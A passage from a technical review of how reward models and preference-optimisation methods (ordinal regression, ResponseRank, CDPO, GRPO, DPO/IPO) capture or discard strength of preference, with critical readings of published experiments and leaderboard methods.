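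Suppose "slightly better" begins at a perceived gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, with matching negative thresholds for the other response. If the true gap is 1, the annotator says "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24% and "tie" 20%. The other 18% of the time, she prefers the worse response. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to maximize the probability of the observed grades.

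For the top grade, ordinal regression gives the same loss as the margin method, except that the margin of 3 is now an estimate. The probability of "much better" is σ(s − 3), so the loss at a gap of 1 is 2.13, as in the table above. The methods differ on the lower grades. If the reward model scores a response 10 points higher and the annotator says "slightly better", the margin loss is almost zero, but ordinal regression gives a loss of about 9 because the gap is far too large for that grade.

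The data do not determine the overall scale of the scores and thresholds. For example, a pair labelled "better" with a gap of 2, between thresholds of 1.5 and 3, has a loss of 1.04. Doubling the scores and thresholds keeps every gap in the same interval but makes the noise relatively smaller, so the loss falls to 0.49. Multiplying them by 10 instead reduces it to 0.007. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that whenever the scores put every training pair in the right interval, stretching the scale lowers the loss, so training would never converge. They prevent this by adding a penalty on the squared thresholds. In their training runs, the thresholds and rewards kept growing without the penalty and levelled off with it.

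The unit of the scores therefore depends on the developer's choice of penalty, which is harmless if the unit is the same for every prompt. A more serious assumption is that one set of thresholds fits all prompts and annotators. This assumption fails if people judge different kinds of responses by different standards.

### Results for ordinal regression

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench, for a total of 12 comparisons. The best version of ordinal regression, which treats the two responses symmetrically, beat all three simpler losses in seven of them. None of the simpler losses was consistently second best. Averaged over all 12 comparisons, the symmetric version scored 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels.

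Each result comes from one training run, and a separate experiment suggests that scores vary between runs by more than these leads. The researchers randomly moved some of the training labels up or down by one grade. The RewardBench average fell from 84.3% to 80.8% when they moved 75% of the labels, but was 84.6% when they moved all of them. The extra random changes can't really have improved the labels, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

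The paper calls this systematic noise and says the thresholds absorb it. But the noise moved grades up and down equally often, so most grades stayed the same on average. An annotator who always exaggerates would be a harder test of the thresholds.

They also tested whether the model could predict the grades themselves, of which there are seven. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordinal regression model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to already trained models that used the simpler losses, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Wang and colleagues report that 22% of pairs in the full dataset have an overall grade of zero (a tie) and another 33% are one grade away. If the held-out pairs are similar, always answering "tie" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of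 the time. Ordinal regression does moderately better than that, and the simpler losses do worse.

The paper reports that ordinal regression made errors 87% less severe, but it compares raw score differences without adjusting for the scale of each model's scores. When the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would make its average error 0.50 too, without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each error by the typical gap in that model's scores.

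The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the scale, fell from 433 to 282. This is better evidence that the grades helped, and it matters because the main results don't include the plain loss.

### Comparing differences

A developer can also avoid assigning numbers to grades by using only their order. This can work because, as Suppes and Winet showed, comparisons between differences can determine utilities. For example, the two people from the first section, with utilities of 0, 1 and 10 and of 0, 9 and 10, disagree about whether the step from worst to middle is larger than the step from middle to best.

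One such answer gives only a rough idea of the utilities, since the second step is larger whether they are 0, 4 and 10 or 0, 1 and 10. With more responses, the developer can look for one that splits the whole range into two equal steps, which must be halfway up. Splitting each half again finds the quarters, then the eighths, and ten rounds place a response to within a thousandth of the range. Any other utilities that fit the answers must have the same halfway points, so they can differ only in their zero and unit.

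The differences can come from separate prompts. Someone who says that the medical correction is a bigger improvement than the spelling fix has started to measure improvements on the two prompts in the same unit, which Whitfill and Slocum showed that ordinary comparisons can't do. To find that it is 500 times as big, she would need a series of intermediate improvements, each twice the size of the last, and nine doublings would be enough.

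### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called ResponseRank. It works with any signal that tends to rise with strength of preference, such as a stated grade, agreement between annotators or response speed. It uses the signal only to rank comparisons.

1. Divide the comparisons into groups within which the signal means roughly the same thing. For response times, one group might contain a single annotator's choices.
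2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from strongest to weakest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of exactly 0 at the bottom of the ranking.
4. Have the reward model calculate the gap s between the chosen and rejected response in each comparison.
5. Train the model to make the ranking probable under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. Each place in the ranking goes to one of the remaining comparisons with probability proportional to e^s.

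The imaginary comparison makes the model learn which response won, because every real comparison ranks above it and so should have a positive gap. If a group contains only one real comparison, the probability that it ranks first is e^s / (e^s + 1), which equals σ(s). The method then reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so a developer can mix comparisons that have a strength signal with others that don't.

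Suppose a group contains one strong and one weak preference, and the reward model gives them gaps of 2 and 1. The probability of the correct ranking is

e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 0.49,

for a loss of 0.72. If the model gives the weak preference the larger gap, the loss is 1.53. The plain loss would be 0.44 in both cases.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, using 30 random train-test splits. On RewardBench 2, using agreement between annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the strength of preference that annotators stated, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.414), and using response times didn't help.

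The stated grades may have done badly partly because there were only two, "slight" and "clear". ResponseRank learns nothing about strength from two comparisons with the same grade, and the uneven split between the grades left fewer useful rankings. The result is therefore weak evidence against grades with more levels.

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a control in which they ranked the comparisons at random. On held-out MultiPref data, training with random rankings still beat Bradley-Terry training of the same length, so the ranking loss evidently reduces overfitting whatever the ranking contains. Bradley-Terry training also did better on this test when the researchers stopped it a third earlier, which is another sign of overfitting. But random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2, so the gain there must have come from the information in annotators' agreement.

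But a 4–0 vote suggests both a stronger preference and a more reliable label than a 3–1 vote. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the vote shares as soft labels would help to separate these two effects, because soft labels also indicate which verdicts are doubtful. If ResponseRank still did better, its advantage would come from how it uses the ranking.

### Preferences over preferences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask directly which of two preferences is stronger. They then use the weaker preference's gap as the margin for the stronger one:

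Loss = −log σ(s_strong − s_weak).

Training treats s_weak as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by shrinking or even reversing the weaker gap, which would teach it the wrong answer about that pair. The method also caps the margin and calculates it from a slowly updated copy of the model, because the loss was unstable without these steps.

They built the method into DPO and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models. They treated the differences between those scores as the true gaps and used them to determine which preference in each pair was stronger. They then withheld the numbers from their own method, although competing methods had access to them.

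One version of the method paired preferences at random, and another used each preference equally often as the stronger one. The table shows how often each model ranked held-out pairs correctly, how well its gaps correlated with the true ones, and how often a separate reward model scored its responses higher than plain DPO's.

| Training method | Held-out accuracy | Correlation with true gaps | RewardBench | Win rate against plain DPO |
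|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.5 | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.8 | 54.9% |
| True gaps as margins | 71.9% | 0.34 | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| True gaps as weights | 72.1% | 0.34 | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Preferences over preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 0.36 | 78.9 | 62.4% |
| Preferences over preferences, equal use | 80.0% | 0.24 | 76.7 | 57.8% |

The constant margin contains no information about preference strength, so its row serves as a control. Replacing it with the true gaps raised the win rate from 54.9% to 61.3%, which suggests that the strength information was useful. However, a larger constant margin might have produced some of that gain, since the true gaps may not average 1.

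Random pairing did slightly better than training on the true gaps, although its labels came from those gaps and contained less information. This may be partly because it trains more on strong preferences. Only the stronger preference in each pair affects the model, so under random pairing the strongest preference in the dataset counts every time it appears and the weakest never does. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this resembles the scaled loss with a margin added.

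The equal-use version shows that a model can get better at ranking responses while getting worse at predicting the strength of preferences. It had the highest held-out accuracy by almost 8 points but the lowest correlation with the true gaps. It gained accuracy on pairs with small gaps and lost it on pairs with large ones. Its responses also won less often than the random version's, so a developer who chose between the two by accuracy alone would pick the wrong one.

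In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the strength of 5,000 preferences from the dataset. All the methods then scored between 73.1 and 73.8 on RewardBench, but the resulting policies still differed. Random pairing won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, while training on the true gaps won 56.9%. No humans supplied the labels in these experiments, so they don't show whether people can compare preferences reliably.

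### A noise level for each prompt

All the methods so far assume that a gap of 1 means the same thing on every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues relax this by estimating a value like choice sharpness for each prompt, which we can write as b. They try two ways of combining it with a margin g:

−log σ(b · s − g) and −log σ(b · (s − g)).

Suppose a prompt has b = 0.5 and a pair has a margin of 2. The first loss sets a target gap of 4, because the noise halves any observed difference. The second keeps the target at 2 but penalizes the model less for missing it.

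Binary choices can't separate b from the size of the gap, but known margins sometimes can. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, given the values inside σ, the margins for a prompt determine b unless adding to each response's score its own fixed number can reproduce them all. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. These margins add up, so adding 2, 1 and 0 to the scores of A, B and C reproduces them all, and b remains unknown. If A instead beats C by 1, no such numbers exist. Summing the values inside σ from A to B to C and back to A then cancels the unknown scores and leaves b times a net margin of 1, which reveals b.

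Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, so the theorem rules out estimating b separately for each prompt. The researchers instead train a small network to predict b from features of the prompt, using gaps from auxiliary models that never trained on that prompt. They keep b between 0.5 and 2 and caution that b may reflect the auxiliary models' mistakes as much as annotators' uncertainty.

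They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3 and used a reward model to compare its responses to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO. Some versions also divided each response's implicit reward by its length.

| Training method | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Grades as margins | 54.8% |
| Grades as margins, estimated b | 55.8% |
| Grades as margins, length correction | 56.6% |
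| Grades as margins, length correction, estimated b | 65.3% |
| SimPO, with a length correction but no grades | 58.9% |

The second loss formula produced the results with an estimated b. On its own, using the grades as margins made only a small difference, and almost none on a 1-billion-parameter model, where the win rate was 50.6%. SimPO, an earlier method, did better than the margins alone without using any grades. The large improvement appeared only when the researchers combined an estimated b with the length correction. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. A developer could measure how much the grades contribute to the 65.3% by retraining the combination with the same margin for every pair.

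## Whether policy optimisation uses the size of rewards

Accurately measuring strength of preference in a reward model helps only if the optimiser uses the size of the model's scores as well as their order. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order. Training with a KL penalty depends heavily on size, but GRPO, which many developers use to train reasoning models, rescales the rewards for each prompt to the same spread.

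### Choosing among drafts

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which response is chosen, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) relies on this in its proofs about the method. According to *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the chosen response outranks, on average, n/(n + 1) of the responses the model might have written, whatever the scores are. That is 80% when n is 4 and 94% when n is 16.

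The size of rewards matters when generating more drafts takes time. Suppose the first few drafts of a limerick score between 0 and 0.1, while those of some medical advice score between 0 and 10. Another draft is probably worth far more on the medical prompt, but rankings of the drafts would not show this. Some of the stopping rules in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* therefore estimate how much another draft would improve the score, which requires the reward values themselves. A developer who divides a fixed number of drafts among prompts also needs scores in a common unit, because each draft given to one prompt is unavailable to the others.

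A softer version picks a draft at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/λ). With two drafts and λ = 1, a 1-point lead gives the better draft a 73% chance, and a 3-point lead gives it a 95% chance. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for bounded rewards, the average reward approaches that of ideal KL-penalised training as n grows, with a relative error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

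### Training with a KL penalty

In the idealised solution from the first section, training with a KL penalty multiplies the starting odds between two responses by

e^((r − r′)/λ).

With λ = 1, a reward gap of 1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one by 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. Suppose the starting model gives the better response 1% of the time. After training, it gives that response 2.7% of the time if the gap is 1 and 17% if the gap is 3. With λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.3 is enough to multiply the odds by 20. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can therefore become large in the policy.

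If a Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices exactly, the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds that people choose one over the other. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of a response by 3 if it wins 75% of the time and by 99 if it wins 99% of the time. So training uses the size of the gap, but that size measures how consistently people chose.

The size of rewards also matters when a model can't foresee the results of its actions, as with the gambles in the first section. Suppose an agent has a quick method of tidying files that earns a reward of 1 nine times out of ten but otherwise deletes something important. The quick method averages 0.8 if a deletion earns −1, and −0.1 if a deletion earns −10. A careful method that always earns 0.6 is worse than the quick one in the first case and better in the second.

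### What GRPO divides away

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from DeepSeek's 2024 work on mathematical reasoning. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and, as Lambert explains, bases training entirely on how each response compares with the others in its group. The comparison produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

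Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean does no harm, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves them consistent with the developer's preferences, even if the constant differs between prompts. This reason does not apply to the division, which rescales the rewards.

| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages |
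|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.05 | −1 and 1 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | −1 and 1 |
| 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 | 0.04 | −1.22, 0 and 1.22 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.41 | −1.22, 0 and 1.22 |
| 0, 1 and 10 | 4.5 | −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41 |
| 0, 9 and 10 | 4.5 | −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. In larger groups, the advantages also show whether the middle response is close to the best or to the worst, so GRPO preserves an interval scale within each prompt. But each prompt has its own unit, and Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem requires all prompts to share one. Even if a developer had perfect dollar values for their example, with a difference of $100 between the two responses to the medical prompt and $0.20 between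 the two responses to a style prompt, standard GRPO would give both pairs advantages of −1 and 1.

Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation also changes the KL penalty, because it has the same effect as multiplying λ by that standard deviation. The penalty is therefore 100 times as heavy relative to the original reward on the prompt with 10 points at stake as on the one with 0.1.

Multiplying every reward on the medical prompt by 500 wouldn't make training reflect the stakes, because training divides by the standard deviation, which grows by the same factor. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) addresses this problem for its own method, which scales rewards by a different amount on each prompt. The scaling is preserved if training subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

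When outcomes are uncertain, the division can reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose a model has to state the chance of an event that happens 70% of the time, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. One response gives 70% and the other 99%. If the event happens, the 99% forecast scores higher by 0.35. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores higher by 3.40. On average, the 70% forecast scores higher by 0.78. After the division, the higher-scoring response in each group gets 1 and the other gets −1, so training favours the 99% forecast, which scores higher 70% of the time.

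*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports this problem in theory and experiments. GRPO pushed models towards overconfident predictions of random outcomes, while the same method without the division produced calibrated predictions.

Very small rewards can also dominate. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the rewards differed almost entirely because of the bonus, and the division scaled these small differences up to full-sized advantages. Making the bonus smaller didn't help, because the division cancelled out its size.

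### Training without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes not dividing by the group's standard deviation. Its method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), also stops dividing by the length of the response. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group mean without dividing is equivalent to an existing method, RLOO, apart from a constant that the learning rate can absorb. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. DAPO keeps the division and discards groups in which every response earned the same reward. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts, as is common in other reinforcement learning. Using one divisor for all prompts preserves the relative sizes of their reward differences.

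Most of this debate concerns mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. For these problems, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much each problem counts. Bay and Yearick explain that, with large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a problem, instead of the average of p. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. In a dataset of 215,608 problems, very easy and very hard problems supplied 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. These weights depend on how hard a problem is for the model, which is not necessarily related to how much anyone needs the answer.

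Tests with learned rewards are more relevant. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, dropping the division improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made responses more diverse. In a smaller diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that dropping it raised scores by an average of 0.06 on a measure of how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty.

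These gains may come from reducing noise rather than from tracking how much is at stake in each prompt. If all the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the differences in their scores are noise, and the division makes that noise as large as the real differences in other groups. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that a lower bound on the error in a prompt's update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* attributes its result to noise, and found that the division had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Win rates can't show which explanation is right, because they count every prompt equally. A developer could test the noise explanation by keeping the division but skipping groups whose scores barely differ. If that produced the same gains, preserving the size of rewards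 across prompts would explain little of them.

There are also reasons to keep the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, taking larger steps where rewards vary less. *GDPO* (2026) reports a case where removing it did harm. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, and GRPO without the division never did. Accuracy was about the same, at 30.2% and 29.3%. Normalising the two rewards separately worked best, with 80.7% correct formats and 32.8% accuracy. Doing so gives both rewards the same spread before they are combined, which is itself a decision about how much format matters relative to correctness.

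### Rewards without preference labels

A program that marks answers right or wrong provides scores without any preference data. With only two possible rewards, there is no intermediate response to misplace, and the average reward is the success rate. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* considers the division often reasonable in this case and objects to it only for finely graded rewards. But giving every solved problem a reward of 1 also treats all problems as equally important. That may suit a set of competition questions better than a mix of tasks that differ widely in importance, such as calculating drug doses and writing limericks.

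Rubrics allow more detailed rewards. A developer might award 5 points for warning about a drug interaction and 1 for plain language. The developer sets the sizes of these rewards directly, so they don't have to be inferred from people's choices. The developer could still ask users whether the warning really matters five times as much. Rubrics also affect how rewards compare across prompts. If every rubric adds up to 10 points, a perfect limerick earns as much as perfect medical advice. Scaling the medical rubric up to 1,000 points would correct this under a method that uses reward size, but standard GRPO would cancel the change.

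### DPO and its relatives

Methods that train directly on pairs of responses have no separate reward to rescale. They differ in their target gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Let Δ be how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Strength of preference in the loss |
|---|---|---|
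| DPO | −log σ(λΔ) | None |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2λ))² | None, since every pair has the same target |
| DPO with an offset | −log σ(λΔ − g) | Offset g, from ratings or a scoring model |
| REBEL | (λΔ − (r − r′))² | Difference between two rewards |
| Cardinal DPO (CDPO) | (λΔ − w)² | Stated willingness to pay, w |

DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation) use only which response won, so any strength of preference they learn comes from how often similar responses win. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes both as maximising a function of the probability of winning, minus a KL penalty. For DPO this function is the log-odds, which have no upper limit, and for IPO it is the probability itself. IPO therefore doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains.

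The difference is large when preferences are nearly unanimous. Suppose λ is 0.1 and there are only two responses. If one wins 75% of the time, the best value of Δ is 11 under DPO and 2.5 under IPO. If it wins 99% of the time, the values are 46 and 4.9. With the usual single label per pair, the winner appears to win 100% of the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that DPO then drives the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever the KL penalty. Under IPO, Δ stops at 5, which multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by 148. That limit applies only to responses in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that IPO can still move the model arbitrarily far from its starting point by giving probability to responses that nobody compared.

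IPO avoids extreme gaps, but it treats a spelling fix and a medical correction alike. DPO with an offset can treat them differently. In the version described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the offset grows with the difference between the two responses' scores. Whitfill and Slocum say that both this method and REBEL take the strength of a preference from a reward model fitted to ordinal data, which would mean that the optimiser uses strengths people never reported. Their description doesn't fully fit the offset method, because *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) used Likert scores in some experiments and a classifier's probabilities in others. The paper also recommends asking people for their degree of preference.

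*REBEL* (2024) collects new responses in rounds and fits the policy to differences in reward by least squares. CDPO, Whitfill and Slocum's method, uses almost the same loss but replaces the reward model's differences with prices from labellers. Δ is zero for every pair before training starts, so the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to Δ is the same for all of them, while CDPO's is 15 times as large for an improvement priced at 3 as for one priced at 0.2. Once Δ for the lower-priced pair exceeds its price, CDPO reduces it, whereas an offset would let it keep growing.

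### Three experiments with CDPO

Whitfill and Slocum first tested CDPO on a problem small enough for a person to judge directly. It used two models whose responses differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, a labeller chose the better response and put a price on the improvement. DPO or CDPO then used these labels to set the proportions of a blend of the two models. The labeller also said which model she preferred overall. Across 401 cases, CDPO gave the larger share of the blend to a preferred model 90.3% of the time, and DPO did so 83.3% of the time.

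The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO alone was right in 32, DPO alone in 4, and the other 12 were ties, which counted as right for both. This split is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the most direct evidence that people's reported strengths of preference can improve a choice between models. But the same person gave both the prices and the final verdict, and may have reached the verdict by adding up her own prices. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so CDPO's advantage may be somewhat inflated.

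The second experiment used ordinary training with preferences simulated by a reward model, which scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. CDPO received the exact difference between the two scores, and DPO received only its sign. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method, then used the same reward model to score new responses to 1,000 prompts. CDPO raised average reward over the starting model's by about 50% more than DPO did. CDPO's average reward was also higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO's was after 14,000. On held-out pairs, the two methods ranked responses about equally well when the difference in reward was small, and CDPO did better when it was larger.

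The same reward model labelled the data and graded the result, so CDPO was trained on the measure used to evaluate it. The experiment shows that an optimiser can make good use of preference strength when it is measured perfectly. It can't show how much of the benefit would remain with human labels, which are noisier and may reflect something other than utility.

The third experiment repeated the training with the real prices in CardinalPrefs.

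| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO prioritises important improvements, while DPO optimises for style. The results fit their theory, since CDPO gained most where the prices were high and did worse on style.

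In absolute terms, both methods ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance. On pairs that differed in substance, both did worse than chance, though CDPO was wrong less often. Human disagreement explains some of this, since two labellers agreed on only about 67% of a small shared set. The style result may also rest on very few pairs, because 66.7% and 55.6% match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9.

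The increase of almost 55% in Arena-Hard wins is small in absolute terms, at 2.1 percentage points, or about ten more wins on the benchmark's 500 prompts. Each method had a single training run, and a second run could easily shift the score by that much. On the knowledge and reasoning tests MMLU, TruthfulQA and AGIEval, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

Changing the KL penalty weight, λ, made a bigger difference to accuracy than most of these comparisons showed. With λ = 0.1, the setting used for the table, the two methods' unweighted accuracy was almost equal. With λ = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%, and weighting the pairs by price widened the gap to 75.6% against 47.2%. With λ = 0.25, both scored 34.0%. Whitfill and Slocum present this as evidence of robustness, because CDPO did at least as well as DPO at every setting. But a model that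 had learned nothing should get about half the pairs right, so 34% suggests a small test set or a problem with the measurement.

CDPO may be sensitive to λ partly because of the scale of the prices. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled them to match the spread of Bradley-Terry rewards, and CDPO's target for Δ is w/λ, so a price of 1 gives a target of 10 when λ is 0.1 and 100 when λ is 0.01. Δ doesn't get near 100 in an ordinary training run. The loss then keeps pushing Δ towards its target on every pair, roughly in proportion to the pair's price, and CDPO behaves much like a method that simply gives higher-priced pairs more weight.

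### Separating the labels from the loss

CDPO differs from DPO in both its labels and its loss function, so none of the three experiments shows how much of the gain came from the prices. A squared loss could help by itself, because training stops widening a gap once it reaches its target.

The missing control is easy to run. If every price equals one half, the CDPO loss becomes

(λΔ − ½)² = λ²(Δ − 1/(2λ))²,

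which is the IPO loss times a constant. Training IPO on the same pairs would therefore keep the squared loss and remove the strength. If it did as well as CDPO, the loss function would deserve the credit. Shuffling the prices among the pairs, while leaving each winner unchanged, would be a stricter test, because it would also preserve how much the prices vary. A developer could then put the prices into DPO as offsets or weights, to find out whether they help without the squared loss.

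Chittepu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, came closer to isolating the effect of preference strength by comparing true gaps with a constant margin under the same kind of loss. But language models supplied those gaps, so a comparison using prices given by people would still be useful.

### Simulated robots and a merging car

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether ResponseRank, their method for training on rankings of preference strength, leads to better policies in four simple control tasks. In three of the tasks a simulated body runs, swims or walks, and in the fourth a car merges onto a highway.

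In such tasks, the order of individual rewards does not reliably show which path is best, because an agent adds up rewards over many steps. A path with two steps worth 2 each has a lower total than a path with one step worth 0 and one worth 5. If a reward model replaced every reward with its square root, the individual steps would keep their order, but the first path would now have the higher total, about 2.8 compared with 2.2.

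For each task, Kaufmann and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of short clips, using the simulator's true rewards to determine which clip was preferred and how strongly. They trained reward models on 4,000 of the pairs, then used those models to train agents. The table gives the agents' final rewards over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Bradley-Terry reward model | ResponseRank reward model |
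|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimming (Swimmer) | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| Walking (Walker2d) | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Merging onto a highway | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

ResponseRank had the higher average on three of the four tasks, but the intervals overlap on all four. On the walking task, it reached a higher peak during training but finished lower. With the most noise added to the simulator's rewards, it fell further behind on that task, scoring 1,637 against 2,392.

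The merging task offers the best hint that the size of rewards mattered. The ResponseRank and Bradley-Terry reward models picked the better clip almost equally often (84.3% and 84.5% of the time), yet the ResponseRank agents earned more on average at all four noise levels. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that ResponseRank's rewards were better shaped for learning, and they leave tests on language-model policies to future work.

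## What evaluations miss when they count only wins

A benchmark that counted correct picks would have rated the two reward models in the merging task about the same, although the agents trained with one of them earned more. Most evaluations of language models also count wins without measuring how large each win is.

### What an Elo gap measures

Leaderboards usually report Bradley-Terry scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. A model that leads by D points should win a share of

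P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of its comparisons. That is 64% for a 100-point lead and 76% for a 200-point lead. Gaps near the top can be much smaller. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind Arena's rankings, comes with an example in which the top ten models span 63 points. The first should therefore beat the tenth only 59% of the time.

A 64% win rate shows how often people prefer a model, but not how much better it is. Voters might prefer model A on 64 prompts out of 100 and model B on the other 36. Or they might prefer A on 28 and call the other 72 ties, each counted as half a win. A never loses in the second case, but its win rate is the same. The wins can also differ in size, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of medical advice and style.

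The gap also depends on the voters. If they all had the same tastes and their choice sharpness b doubled, a 100-point lead would become a 200-point lead even if neither model changed.

### Ties and style

Evaluations commonly count a tie as half a win for each model. *SciArena* (2025) does this when ranking models on questions about scientific literature. But a tie need not mean that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that rating systems predicted votes 1–3% better if they ignored ties when updating the scores. Ties were more common on very easy and highly objective questions, so they may reflect the question more than the models.

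Arena turns some ordinary chats into battles between two models, and since May 2026 it has counted the votes from these battles in its rankings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it discards the battles that users skip, so none of the votes it counts from this source are ties. Arena shows statistical ties between models separately, by giving each model a unique rank along with the range of ranks that its margin of error allows.

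Users in Arena's regular battles can also vote "both bad". This is the only option that records anything about absolute quality, but the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent it, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* excludes these votes from its analysis.

Leaderboards do more about style. In 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment for answer length, headers, bold text and lists. The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

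log-odds = r(A) − r(B) + c · (difference in style).

The votes determine both c and the scores. Suppose A's answers are longer than B's, and the extra length raises A's log-odds of winning by 0.3. A then has to win more than 57% of its comparisons with B to get the higher score. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Arena has since added corrections for two biases in its converted chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies.

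Style control can stop a model from climbing the rankings through formatting alone, but it doesn't weight the remaining wins by importance. It may also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain something useful.

### One ranking for different users and tasks

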